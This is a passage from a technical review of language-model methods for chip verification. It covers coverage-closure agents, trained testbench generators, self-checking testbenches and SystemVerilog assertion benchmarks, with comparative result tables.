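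Newer models do much better. In *Understanding Inference-Time Token Allocation and Coverage Limits in Agentic Hardware Verification*, Patel, Chhabria and Arora (2026) built a loop called CovAgent around GPT-5.2 and ran it on 19 designs. Coverage reached 100% on the 13 easier designs and levelled off between 96% and 99% on the six harder ones, which were up to 8,580 lines long. Two of those six were versions of the random-number generator and the memory-card controller on which Spec2Cov had reached only about half. The comparison is loose because the tools and the form of the feedback changed along with the model. A second experiment, which isolates the effect of the model better, put the smaller GPT-5-mini into the same framework. Results on simple designs stayed similar, but coverage of complex ones fell by up to 29 percentage points.

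A verification expert examined the coverage points that CovAgent missed. About 40% needed several steps of a communication protocol in the right order, and another 50% needed coordinated activity in several modules to fill a deep pipeline. These are longer versions of the problem that GPT-4 Turbo failed to solve on state machines.

### Training a model on coverage

In the loops described so far, the model stays the same and coverage only changes the next prompt. Coverage can also be used to train the model, because it gives every test a score without human labels.

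In *TB or Not TB*, Nadimi, Filom and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of testbenches. For each design in a large collection, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two testbenches, and a simulator measured the code, branch and functional coverage of each. The testbench with the higher average coverage became the preferred one in the pair. This produced 182,870 pairs, and no simulator had to run during training.

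The method adapts direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model on comparisons. Call the better testbench A and the worse one B. The training program adjusts the model to reduce this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( w × [r(A) − r(B)] ), with r(y) = log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the model now gives to testbench y for this design, and π₀(y) is the probability it gave before training. So r(A) is positive if the model has become more likely to write A. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model shifts probability from B to A. Nadimi and colleagues added the weight w, which grows with the difference in coverage between the two testbenches. If w is proportional to that difference, then at the start of training a pair that differs by 40 percentage points affects the model eight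 times as strongly as a pair that differs by 5.

When each model is judged by its best of 20 attempts, the trained models improved code coverage by up to 77% over the same models before training, and they beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's average over the 20 attempts was still higher. The best attempt is a fair measure if a team can run 20 simulations, because the team can keep the good tests and discard the others. The gains in functional coverage are harder to interpret because each model wrote its own bins. Nadimi and colleagues caution that these figures show only that the model can write valid bins, which might still be the wrong ones.

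Preference training of this kind teaches a model to write a good first draft, but a loop also needs a model that can repair a bad one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4Cov*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters for both tasks, using records of tests that had already run. The model wrote several drafts for a design, and the program selected the one with the lowest coverage. A larger model, and in a later stage the small model itself, then proposed revisions of that draft. The program kept the revision with the largest gain, provided the gain exceeded a minimum. Training then reduced

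−log π(revised test | design, old test, simulator feedback)

so that the model became more likely to produce the successful revision when it met a similar failure. The worst drafts were the most useful starting points because they leave the most to repair.

Six months later, *CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), by a group that included several of the same researchers, put the simulator inside the training process. The group started from the LLM4Cov model and used reinforcement learning. A testbench that runs and covers a fraction c of the design earns a reward of 1 + c, and one that fails to compile or run earns nothing. The model writes several candidates for the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The group trained three such models and combined their strengths in one.

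Both projects used the same 83 designs for their main test, with coverage targets set by verification engineers. The table gives the share of trials that met the target:

| Model | Parameters | First draft | After up to three revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before training | 4 billion | 14.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder, the teacher in LLM4Cov | 30 billion | 28.4% | 63.9% |
| LLM4Cov | 4 billion | 50.6% | 69.2% |
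| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 32.5% | 74.5% |
| CHORUS | 4 billion | 78.8% | 88.0% |

Part of the early gain came from learning to write code that runs. Before training, only 61% of the small model's testbenches compiled and completed a simulation, even after revisions. The first stage of LLM4Cov raised this to 88%.

The later gains come more from reading conditions correctly. One of the 83 designs, an image filter that finds edges, needs nine valid pixels in consecutive cycles before it can compute anything. One of the three CHORUS models switched the `valid_in` signal off between pixels, which reset the filter's counter each time. Its tests compiled and ran, but the outputs that depend on a full set of pixels never changed. This model missed the target in all five trials, while another of the three met it in all five. The two models had almost identical overall pass rates, so an average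 over many designs is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed on a particular one.

### Tokens and simulator runs

Providers usually charge for language models by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. CovAgent used about 10,000 to 30,000 tokens to reach full coverage of an easy design and 55,000 to 175,000 on a hard one. Only 12% to 18% of the tokens were testbench code, and the rest were used for reading the design, reasoning, coverage reports and repairs. As in manual work, the last few per cent of coverage took a large share of the effort.

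How a team organises the loop can considerably change the number of tokens it uses. Patel and colleagues compared CovAgent with a general coding agent that used the same model and had free access to the simulator. The general agent used many tokens navigating files and interpreting raw reports. CovAgent had a single command that saved, compiled and simulated a test, then returned a short list of coverage gaps. It achieved equal or better coverage with 4 to 13 times fewer tokens.

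ARGUS, a system built by Mohan at Google, saves tokens by grouping coverage gaps that have a common cause. If no test switches an encryption block to decryption, for example, thousands of lines, conditions and bits stay uncovered, and a simple loop would ask the model about each one. ARGUS groups them by the operating mode or state they depend on and requests one test per group. On five blocks, this reduced token use by a factor of 27 to 96. Once a module has ten or fewer gaps, ARGUS examines them one by one.

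Simulator time may matter more than tokens on large designs. The training data for LLM4Cov took 420,000 simulator runs, most likely of a few seconds each, which Zhang and colleagues give as typical for academic work. On the Infineon radar processor from the previous section, where one test takes about two hours, the same number of runs would take 1,000 machines 35 days. The loop also has to wait for each result before it can write the next test, so 20 rounds take 40 hours. In that time, 1,000 machines could run 20,000 random tests. A model is therefore worth using mainly on targets that random tests would hardly ever hit, or if the team runs many loops in parallel.

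### Targets that no test can reach

Some targets remain uncovered because no legal input can reach them. If a memory has 128 rows but its address bus has 16 bits, seven bits are enough to select a row and the other nine may never change. A team can remove such a target from the coverage total by writing a waiver, also called an exclusion, with a reason. Waivers keep the loop from using tokens on impossible targets, but a careless team could also reach 100% coverage by waiving targets that are reachable but hard to cover.

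A mistaken waiver is more dangerous than a mistaken test. Simulation shows when a test misses its target, but once a waiver removes a target, nothing prompts anyone to look at it again. ARGUS therefore backs each waiver with a proof, derived from the structure of the code, that no legal input can reach the target. On a serial-port block, its tests covered 96.5% of the targets, and 70 waivers accounted for the rest. On an encryption block, the tests covered 78.5% and ARGUS waived 4,120 targets. On part of an AI accelerator, the tests covered 65.4% and ARGUS waived 2,756. All three blocks then counted as fully covered. Mohan reports no false waivers among more than 21,000.

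Nearly all the exclusions in the encryption block were single bits that never changed. Many belonged to a protection against attackers who monitor the chip's power use, which was switched off in the tested configuration. The proofs behind these exclusions hold only for that configuration. If a team later switched the protection on, it would have to discard them and write new tests.

The expert attributed a much smaller share of the gaps that CovAgent left, about 7%, to disabled hardware, dead code or targets that would take an impossibly long simulation to reach. The rest were reachable, but the model had failed to find the inputs. The two projects may differ so much because 97% of the targets in Mohan's encryption block are single bits, many of which a configuration can fix at a constant value. A model's failure to reach a target after many attempts is not evidence that the target is unreachable.

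Even a correct proof can lead to a bad waiver. Suppose the engineer adds a bin to the faulty queue for the case where the queue is full and both `do_read` and `do_write` are high. The faulty line defines `do_write` as `wr_en && !full`, so `do_write` can never be high when the queue is full. A formal tool would correctly prove that the bin is unreachable. But the specification requires this event, and the bin is empty because of the bug. Waiving the bin would discard the best clue to that bug. CovAgent's instructions list "potential bug" as a possible explanation for a gap, and its exclusion lists go to a person for review. The reviewer has to check each target against the specification as well as the code.

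The same kind of loop can use a formal tool. *Agentic AI-based Coverage Closure for Formal Verification* (2026) describes an agent that reads the tool's coverage report, looks for uncovered or unreachable parts of the RTL, and writes new properties aimed at them.

### Would an older method have done as well?

Zheng and colleagues argue that new methods should be compared with random testing, fuzzing and earlier coverage-directed methods where these apply, and that researchers should report the number of simulations, failed repairs and tokens. Few studies come close to this. LLM4DV used random inputs and a formal tool as baselines, and VerilogReader used random testing with a one-minute limit. Lowe and colleagues used no outside baseline for Spec2Cov because they knew of no earlier system for the same task, but they could have run the initial constrained-random test for as long as the full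 loop as a baseline. *TB or Not TB*, LLM4Cov and CHORUS compared language models mainly with other language models.

None of these six studies tried a fuzzer or a learner such as the Bayesian optimiser described in the previous section, which filled 56 bins in OpenTitan blocks. There is good evidence that models reach behaviour that naive random inputs miss, and that they have become much better at it. It is not yet known how often they reach behaviour that a well-tuned classical method would also miss. An experiment could settle this by giving both methods the same design, the same starting tests and the same amount of simulator time. The two can also work together, with random tests covering the easy targets and a model writing tests for the rest. Newer agents such as UCAgent, which Zheng and colleagues place in this line of work, make the coverage loop one part of a longer verification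 process.

Suppose the loop has produced the missing test for the faulty queue, but nothing compares the queue's output with its input. The test fills the bin, the queue loses word 17, and the loop moves on to its next target. The lost word would not change the CHORUS reward either, because that depends only on whether the test runs and how much it covers. Zhang and colleagues leave checkers to future work, whereas ARGUS runs each test against a reference model, which would expose the lost word. For a new design, someone has to write that reference model, and a language model that misread the specification could build its misreading into the reference model.

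## Can AI build a testbench that tells right from wrong?

A test can fill every coverage bin and find no bugs if no checker compares the design's outputs with the correct ones. Writing the checker is harder than writing the stimulus, because someone has to know the right answer without consulting the design. A coverage report shows when a model's test misses its target, but no tool reports that an expected value is wrong. A mismatch between the design and the checker means that at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

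Suppose a language model writes the reference model for the 16-entry queue and omits the rule about simultaneous reads. The reference model's list then drops every write that arrives while it holds 16 words. The faulty queue and the list both drop word 17, so all later outputs match and the testbench passes the faulty queue. After the designer corrects the queue, it outputs word 17 where the list has word 18, and the testbench reports an error in a correct design.

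Engineers sometimes have another source of right answers, such as an older, working version of the block or a published standard with example inputs and outputs. They can also check a relation that the outputs must satisfy. For example, decrypting a message that an encryption block has just encrypted should return the original, although a block that left the data unchanged in both directions would also pass. For most new logic, the only source of right answers is the specification, which is usually in English.

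### Inputs, checkers and whole environments

Researchers use the term "testbench generation" for tasks of very different difficulty. LLM4DV and VerilogReader, from the previous section, generate only inputs. A self-checking testbench also has to compute the expected outputs and compare them with the design's. A UVM environment also has to divide this work among reusable components. An environment can follow every UVM convention and still have an incorrect reference model or no reference model at all.

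Published figures often measure only the easier parts of building a testbench. *ChatTest* (Wan, Su and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and a fine-tuned smaller model to generate testbenches for 20 open-source designs of up to 4,473 lines. It reports 87.75% functional coverage and a "pass rate", the share of testbenches that run without syntax errors. Neither figure would fall if the testbenches stopped checking whether the designs' outputs were correct.

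### Counting planted faults

Mutation testing measures the stimulus and the checker together. It plants one small fault in each of several copies of a design, called mutants, and counts how many the testbench rejects. If the testbench rejects 14 of 20 mutants of the queue, its mutation score is 70%.

The engineer then has to look at the other six, which might have survived for different reasons:

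- Two behave exactly like the original. One replaces `count == 16` with `count >= 16`, and the other replaces `count != 0` with `count > 0`. Since `count` never goes below 0 or above 16, no testbench should reject either. Without them the score is 14/18, or 78%.
- Three go wrong only when a read and a write arrive together at a full queue, and the tests never produced that situation. Better stimulus would catch them.
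- One drops the last word and raises `empty` too early. The tests trigger this fault, but the checker relies on the design's `empty` signal and skips the comparison. Here the checker needs repair, and more tests would not help.

A testbench that scores 70% may catch more or less than 70% of real bugs. With only twenty mutants, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 85%, even if the mutants were drawn at random from all possible small faults. Real bugs also differ from small edits. A designer who misreads the specification or forgets a feature may produce a design that no single-line change would reproduce.

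The score also doesn't measure the opposite error, rejecting a correct design. A testbench that rejected everything would score 100%. The engineer therefore has to run the testbench on correct designs too, preferably several, since two correct queues can differ internally and in any timing that the specification leaves open. If the testbench rejects two out of ten correct designs, its false-alarm rate is 20%. A false alarm wastes an engineer's time, and it can do more damage in an automatic repair loop, which may alter a correct design until it passes a wrong testbench. Researchers also use mutants to grade sets of assertions.

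### Expected answers from a language model

Systematic attempts to have a language model write the whole self-checking testbench began in 2024. *AutoBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the circuit and a list of its ports. It withheld the RTL because an error there could lead the model to write a testbench that checks for the wrong output.

AutoBench first has the model list test scenarios, such as setting all 100 inputs of a logic gate to zero. The model then writes a driver in Verilog, which applies the inputs for each scenario and saves the design's signals to a file. It also writes a checker in Python, which reads the file, computes the expected outputs and compares them with the saved signals. The team chose Python because models are trained on far more Python than Verilog, and because a checker in a different language is less likely to repeat mistakes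 in the design's code. A script confirms that the driver includes every scenario, since models tended to stop after a few. AutoBench sends the simulator's error messages back to the model, but it doesn't check whether the expected outputs are right.

The evaluation used 156 exercises from HDLBits, a website that teaches Verilog. A testbench passed if it accepted the correct solution and gave the same verdict as a trusted testbench on at least 80% of about ten mutants. With one attempt per exercise, AutoBench produced a passing testbench for 44.8% of the exercises, compared with 28.5% when the model wrote the testbench in one step.

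One result from Qiu and colleagues shows why both kinds of error matter. They also counted the exercises on which at least one of ten testbenches accepted the correct solution, and direct prompting beat AutoBench, 93% to 88%. Its simpler testbenches checked less, so they had fewer chances to reject a correct design by mistake. When the measure also included results on the mutants, AutoBench led 77% to 65%.

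Later that year, *CorrectBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added a way to test the testbench without a correct design. GPT-4o writes 20 versions of the design from the same description, some of which will probably be wrong. The program runs the testbench on all of them and records whether each design agrees with it in each scenario. If more than 25% of the designs agree with the testbench in every scenario, the program accepts it. Otherwise, the program marks the testbench as wrong if at least 70% of the designs disagree with it in any one scenario.

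When the program rejects a testbench, it sends the model a list of the scenarios that look wrong and prompts it to explain why the error occurred, where it is in the code and how to correct it. After three failed corrections, the program starts again from the beginning, up to ten times. The 70% rule correctly judged 88.85% of 1,560 testbenches already known to be right or wrong.

The table gives the share of testbenches that passed in each experiment:

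| Method | Model | All 156 exercises | 81 circuits without memory | 75 circuits with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.5% | 47.7% | 7.7% |
| AutoBench | GPT-4 Turbo | 44.8% | 62.2% | 26.0% |
| One-step prompt | GPT-4o | 33.3% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| AutoBench | GPT-4o | 52.2% | 69.1% | 33.9% |
| CorrectBench | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 84.2% | 54.9% |

Circuits with memory are harder because the checker has to track their history and compare outputs in the right cycle. Most of CorrectBench's gain came from detecting bad testbenches. Of the roughly 27 exercises it passed because of the new steps, about 18 needed only a newly generated testbench, and about 9 needed the model to correct its code.

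The vote works if the 20 designs make different mistakes, which Qiu and colleagues assume they tend to do. An ambiguous specification could lead many of them to make the same mistake. Suppose 15 of the 20 generated queues wrongly refuse word 17 and the other five are correct. A correct testbench would disagree with 75% of the designs in that scenario. Exactly 25% would agree with it in every scenario, but the exception requires more than 25%, so CorrectBench would reject the correct testbench and ask the model to repair it.

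A third system from the group, ConfiBench, masks individual scenarios and combines several generated testbenches into an ensemble. Masking presumably keeps a few unreliable expected values from spoiling an otherwise good testbench. Xu, Li and Schlichtmann (2026), in *LLM for EDA in Front-End Design*, report that ConfiBench passed 72.22% of the exercises, about three more than CorrectBench. They consider coverage closure and complete testing of corner cases still unsolved.

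These pass rates come mostly from models that are now at least two generations behind. *Structured Testbench Generation for LLM-Driven HDL Design and Verification-Oriented Data Curation* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a loop modelled on ConfiBench. It tested the same number of exercises as ConfiBench, taken from VerilogEval, a benchmark that also draws on HDLBits, with about ten correct and ten faulty designs for each. The testbenches gave the right verdict on 90.6% of the 3,046 designs. This figure is not directly comparable with ConfiBench's 72%, which counts whole testbenches that meet a threshold rather than single verdicts. The best models of late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-OSS-120B and can probably do better.

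However, an average over correct and faulty designs can hide false passes. Huang and colleagues' breakdown implies that the testbenches accepted about 240 of roughly 1,500 faulty designs, for a mutation score of about 84%. The designs were also small exercises, and the model would have many more chances to misread the specification of a larger block.

*ChipBench* (2026) separately tests how well AI models write reference models, the part of the job that matters most for the checker. The models write them in Python or one of two C++-based forms, SystemC and CXXRTL. A tool then feeds random inputs to each reference model and to a trusted Verilog design and compares their outputs. It ignores outputs during reset, when harmless differences could cause false alarms.

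### When a trusted design already exists

Huang and colleagues' own system, STG, requires a trusted implementation to supply the expected outputs, rather than generating them with a language model. It gives this implementation and the design under test the same inputs and compares their outputs. The only remaining task is choosing the inputs, which STG does mostly with fixed rules and templates.

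A program first reads the design's ports and sorts the inputs into clock, reset, control and data by their names and widths. What it does next depends on the design:

- For a circuit without a clock, it tries every combination of the control inputs with random data. Four control bits give 16 combinations.
- For a clocked circuit, it also changes inputs in the middle of a cycle and compares outputs both then and at the clock edges. The checkers in AutoBench and its successors see one snapshot per cycle, so they can miss an output that reacts sooner. STG then repeats the run with resets at random moments.
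- For a state machine, it can extract a graph of the states and follow every transition. If a transition requires `ack` to be 0 and a counter to reach 3, the testbench sets `ack` and waits for the counter.

The state-machine method sometimes needs a language model to extract the graph. Huang and colleagues showed its value on a detector with 15 states that looks for one particular series of 15 bits. Random inputs never reached the last four states, while the guided search covered every transition. The main comparison did not use it, because the general method for clocked circuits already covered the small VerilogEval designs well:

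| | Iterative prompting | STG |
|---|---|---|
| Time to generate a testbench | 92.4 s | 0.13 s |
| Line coverage | 93.97% | 95.88% |
| Toggle coverage (signal bits that switched) | 85.40% | 95.77% |
| Correct verdicts | 90.6% | 97.5% |

STG accepted about 75 of the faulty designs, less than a third as many as the prompted testbenches did. The comparison of verdicts is partly unfair to ConfiBench, whose method is meant for cases where no trusted design exists and the model has to work out the expected outputs. STG's advantages in speed and coverage do not depend on those outputs, and suggest that asking a model to write the routine parts of a testbench from scratch wastes effort. In a separate run on about 115,000 designs, all of STG's testbenches compiled, compared with 71.3% of those the model wrote in a single pass.

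The experiment also revealed false alarms in VerilogEval's own testbenches. Some of them changed the inputs and compared the outputs on the same clock edge, and the simulator was free to do either first. The checker could then compare a design's new output with the reference's old one and reject a correct design. Huang and colleagues fixed this by adding a short delay before each input change.

A trusted design is available in benchmarks, when filtering training data, and when a team rewrites a block that already works, but not for new logic. STG can instead accept a reference model written by a language model, but its verdicts are then only as reliable as that reference. Huang and colleagues did not evaluate this mode.

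### Limiting what the model writes in UVM

UVM means a model has to get more code right. Even a small environment has about a dozen kinds of component, and an error in one can stop the rest from working. *VerifLLMBench* (Murthy, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) introduced an open-source benchmark for testbenches that language models generate. The systems with the best results reported since then give the model less to write.

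UVM², from 2025, was an early attempt at this. *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, a survey by Liu, Lu and colleagues, describes it as dividing the work among three agents, which plan the tests, write the components and use coverage reports to improve the stimulus. It uses templates for the regular components and leaves the more complex behaviour to the model.

*HAVEN* (Meng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) went further by having the model write almost no SystemVerilog. GPT-5.2 reads the specification and fills in a structured plan that lists the design's signals, its bus protocol and the connections between components. A bus protocol is the set of rules blocks follow to exchange data over shared wires, including which signal must wait for which. A conventional program then inserts the plan's names and widths into templates that people have already checked.

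HAVEN generates stimulus in a similar way. The model composes each test from ten kinds of step, such as "write this register" or "read this register until a bit changes", and a program translates the steps into UVM code. For example, to test whether a network controller had sent a message, the model used one step to load the message and another to wait for the status bit that confirms transmission. The program adds the signal timing and a time limit, which models often omit.

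All 19 of HAVEN's testbenches compiled after one to four rounds of automatic corrections. When Meng and colleagues removed the templates and had the model write every component for three of the designs, none of those three testbenches compiled. The model confused two forms of assignment that behave differently at a clock edge, referred to signals that did not exist and sampled outputs at the wrong moment. With the templates, a complete testbench cost an average of $0.37 in model fees.

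Ready-made tests that involve no model, such as filling and draining every queue or switching every bit of a register, reached 84.6% code coverage on their own. Three rounds of tests that the model composed raised it to 90.6%. The model helped most on a memory interface with a long start-up procedure, where coverage rose from 41.6% to 89.2%. It did not help on a controller for I²C, a simple two-wire bus, because the remaining cases need two devices to compete for the bus and HAVEN cannot coordinate them.

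In *UVMarvel*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) worked on subsystems, in which several blocks interact. Before the automated work starts, people condense the specification into an intermediate representation, a structured summary of the module's interfaces, registers, timing and functions. The team also built a library of UVM code for five bus protocols. The model may adapt marked parts of this code, such as signal names and address ranges, but not the order of signals in each exchange.

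Coverage was nearly 30% lower on average when the model worked from the original specification instead of the summary, often because it left out monitors or failed to connect registers to the bus. The library helped most with AXI, a common protocol that sends addresses, data and responses on separate channels. It raised the share of generated AXI components that worked from under 7% to over 90%.

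To improve coverage, UVMarvel traces each uncovered item back through the RTL and shows the model only the statements that affect it. On these subsystems, this raised coverage by 11.5% on average. Showing the model the whole design raised it by only 3.4%, while Vizier, an older Google optimiser that does not read the code, raised it by 6.7%.

The figures for UVM² in this table are those that Meng and colleagues give:

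| System | Designs | Lines of RTL | Code coverage | Functional coverage | Parts built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UVM² | 9 | up to about 1,600 | 87.4% | 89.6% | templates for 5 of 12 components |
| HAVEN | 19 | 180 to about 11,000 | 90.6% | 87.9% | templates for all components, including drivers for 3 protocols and models of 7 kinds of attached device |
| UVMarvel | 6 | about 800 to over 3,000 | 95.7% | 95.7% | a summary of each specification, a library for 5 protocols, and the coverage bins |

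The functional coverage figures for HAVEN and UVMarvel are not comparable because HAVEN generated its own coverage bins, while experienced engineers wrote UVMarvel's. HAVEN's code coverage was 3.6 percentage points higher than UVM²'s on the nine designs they share, but HAVEN also used a newer model.

Some of the hand-built parts take more work than others. Meng and colleagues wrote HAVEN's templates in about an hour with AI coding tools, and one driver template worked for eight designs of very different sizes. A team has to do this work only once per protocol. UVMarvel's summary has to be written for every design, and Ye and colleagues left that work out of their timing. They report that UVMarvel reached 90% coverage in 4.5 hours, about 20 times faster than experts. Both times exclude the planning stage, which is also when an engineer reads the specification closely enough to decide what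 the design should do.

Neither HAVEN nor UVMarvel has a published mutation score, so it is hard to say how many faults their testbenches would catch. UVMarvel comes closer to testing its checkers, because Ye and colleagues counted a generated testbench as successful only if it ran, its checkers passed, and the outputs matched a reference built by experienced engineers. 93.3% met that standard. This is good evidence that the checkers don't raise false alarms, but a checker that accepted every output would also pass.

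HAVEN's results are even less informative about its checker. HAVEN uses the same scoreboard template for an encryption engine, a timer and an Ethernet controller, and the language model supplies only rules for the input fields. It is unclear where the template would get the expected outputs for each design. To find logic errors with such an environment, a team would probably still have to write a reference model, or have a language model write one and then check it. Planting 20 faults in each of HAVEN's 19 designs would take only 380 further simulations per test suite, and would show how much of that work remains.

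## Can AI write the properties a chip must satisfy, and prove them?

An assertion states only one requirement, so it is much shorter than a reference model, which has to compute every output of a design. A formal tool can also try to prove the assertion. Language models now usually write assertions with valid syntax, and they can help a prover finish proofs it could not complete alone. However, the assertions they write for larger designs miss most planted faults, and a successful proof does not show that the property matches the specification.

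### One rule, written well and badly

Take this rule for the 16-entry queue: if the queue accepts one word and releases another in the same cycle, it must hold as many words afterwards as before. In SystemVerilog:

```systemverilog
assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst)
  wr_en && wr_ready && rd_en && count != 0 |=> $stable(count));
```

The first line makes the tool evaluate the rule at each rising clock edge, except during reset. Left of the arrow, `wr_en && wr_ready` means the queue accepts a word from the producer, and `rd_en && count != 0` means the consumer takes a word from a non-empty queue. The arrow `|=>` moves the check to the next cycle, where `$stable(count)` requires `count` to be the same as in the cycle before. A formal tool finds the familiar counterexample on the faulty queue, in which `count` drops from 16 to 15, and proves the assertion on the corrected queue.

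**Off by one cycle.** The similar arrow `|->` applies the right side in the same cycle. The assertion would then compare `count` with its value before the simultaneous read and write, and it would reject a correct queue whenever a lone write came one cycle earlier. The engineer would at least see a counterexample. But the same slip in the narrower assertion from the first section produces this:

```systemverilog
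full && wr_en && rd_en |-> full
```

This is true of any design, because the right side repeats part of the left. The tool would prove it on the faulty queue.

A proof is **vacuous** if the left side of the rule can never be true. Suppose a language model assumes that `wr_ready` is low when the queue accepts a word, and writes `!wr_ready` in the rule. The left side now requires a read in a cycle when `wr_ready` is low, which never happens because the queue always raises `wr_ready` during a read. A tool can detect this by searching for any input sequence that makes the left side true.

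**Over-constrained.** The original assertion also passes on the faulty queue under the assumption from the first section, that the producer never writes to a full queue:

```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) full |-> !wr_en);
```

A vacuity check does not help this time, because simultaneous reads and writes still occur when the queue holds between 1 and 15 words. The engineer has to compare the assumption with the specification or check it as an assertion on the block that drives the queue.

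Timing errors also appear in published examples. *LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (Müller, Liu and Drechsler, 2026) includes an assertion for an arithmetic unit that stores the sum of its two operands at each clock edge. The sum appears one cycle after the operands, but the assertion compares it with the operands from that later cycle. The assertion would reject a correct unit whenever the operands change.

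### What each check establishes

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AssertLLM2*, grade assertions with several checks, because an assertion can pass some of them and still be useless. Consider `full |-> !empty`, which requires that the queue is never full and empty at once:

- A syntax check establishes that the tool can read the assertion. This one passes.
- A proof on a trusted version of the RTL establishes that the correct design never violates the assertion. This one passes again, since `count` cannot equal 16 and 0 together.
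- Cone-of-influence coverage is the share of the design's logic that could affect the signals in the assertion. Here the cone includes everything that changes `count`, so the assertion seems to test the read and write logic.
- Proof coverage is the share of the logic that the solver needed for the proof. Here it needed only the two comparisons with 16 and 0.
- Mutant detection shows whether the assertion fails on designs with planted faults. This one would miss every fault in the logic that decides when to read and write.

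The proof and mutant checks rely on a trusted design in place of the specification. A team verifying new logic has no such design and may be tempted to use the RTL it is trying to verify.

### Assertions derived from faulty code

A language model that reads the faulty queue could reasonably infer that a full queue ignores writes, and turn that into an assertion:

```systemverilog
full && wr_en && rd_en |=> count == 15
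```

The formal tool would prove this assertion on the faulty queue, because the assertion accurately describes what the code does. Once the designer corrected the code, the assertion would fail. *ChatSVA* (2026) calls this risk "co-source errors", and its comparison therefore excludes methods that read the RTL.

Liu and colleagues describe AutoSVA2, in which researchers refined their instructions to GPT-4 over 23 rounds of feedback from a formal tool. GPT-4 could then write correct assertions from buggy RTL without copying the bug, presumably because it inferred what the code was meant to do.

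Wu and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the specification together with RTL that contained five planted bugs. On an encryption block and a Fourier-transform block, the model's assertions caught more of the bugs than those it wrote when given the correct RTL, probably because contradictions between the RTL and the specification helped it decide what to check. On two larger designs, a processor and a coprocessor, the results were much worse with the buggy RTL. Wu and colleagues think the model followed the RTL where it should have followed the specification.

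### Translating a single requirement

The simplest test is to give a model one requirement in English and compare the assertion it writes with a reference. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes two tests of this kind. One has 79 requirements that experts wrote for common blocks such as queues, arbiters and counters. The other has 300 randomly generated assertions, which GPT-4o described in English. A formal tool checks whether the model's assertion and the reference imply each other. If only one implies the other, the model gets partial credit.

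Partial credit can be generous. One requirement was that after each write to a queue, data eventually leaves it. GPT-4o wrote:

```systemverilog
wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop
```

This assertion requires a read at least one cycle after the write, although the reference also allows one in the same cycle. It lacks the keyword `strong`, without which SystemVerilog does not count an endless wait as a violation, so the assertion can never fail. It earned partial credit because any assertion implies one that is always true, so the reference implies this one.

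In 2024, GPT-4o matched the expert's assertion exactly on 45.6% of the 79 requirements. More recent scores come from Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*:

| Model | Expert requirements, one attempt | Expert requirements, any of ten attempts | Generated assertions, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 78.1% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 92.7% | 81.8% |
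| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.6% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| CodeV-SVA-14B, specialised | 75.8% | 90.4% | 84.0% |
| Zou and colleagues' model, specialised | 78.8% | 93.4% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o scored 18 points higher here than in the original experiment, so differences in the testing procedure or model version must account for some of the apparent progress since 2024. The table omits the newest general models, which would probably do better than GPT-5. The "any of ten" column is useful only to a team that can tell which of the ten assertions is right.

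The best model in the table has 7 billion parameters. Zou and colleagues trained it to imitate CodeV-SVA-14B, which is twice its size. During training, the small model wrote several assertions for each requirement, and a free formal checker compared them with the reference. Equivalent assertions received a weight of 1, those that were too weak 0.6, and those that were too strict 0.4. The program discarded the rest. The small model scored three points higher than CodeV-SVA-14B, a difference well within the uncertainty of a test with 79 questions.

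These questions also contain little of the timing that makes assertions difficult. Of the 79 references, 62 have no operators that refer to other cycles. *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs* (2026) sorted its test cases by how deeply the expressions were nested. Gemini-3-Flash did best of the general models tested, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, but its accuracy fell from about 65% at the second of four levels to about 45% at the deepest. The accuracy of a specialised model with 8 billion parameters fell from 89% to 62%.

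### Writing assertions for a whole design

An engineer also has to decide what to assert. In FVEval's third test, the model gets only the RTL and has to write the most important assertion. The test accepts any assertion that the formal tool can prove, so a tautology such as `full |-> full` would pass. GPT-4o succeeded within five attempts 90% of the time on state machines and 43% of the time on arithmetic pipelines.

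*AssertionBench* (Pulavarthi, Nandal and colleagues, 2024) asked four models to write assertions for about 100 Verilog designs of up to 1,250 lines. The models first saw one or five small example designs with verified assertions. No model averaged more than 44% valid assertions, and a formal tool found counterexamples to as many as 63%. More examples did not always help. Llama 3 70B's share of valid assertions fell from 31% to 24% when it saw five examples instead of one, and it sometimes switched to another programming language, such as Java. These models are now obsolete, and the benchmark did not measure whether valid assertions were useful.

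AssertLLM2 measures usefulness more directly. It has 83 designs, averaging about 2,900 lines, and each comes with a cleaned-up specification, a trusted version of the RTL and 20 copies with one planted fault each. In the main test, the model sees only the specification. The tool discards assertions that it cannot prove on the trusted RTL and runs the others on the faulty copies. The table gives averages over three runs:

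| Model | Valid syntax | Assertions proved, per design | Cone-of-influence coverage | Proof coverage | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 21 of 38 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.0% | 22 of 30 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3% | 13 of 20 | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.9% | 13 of 22 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 77.9% | 8 of 18 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% |
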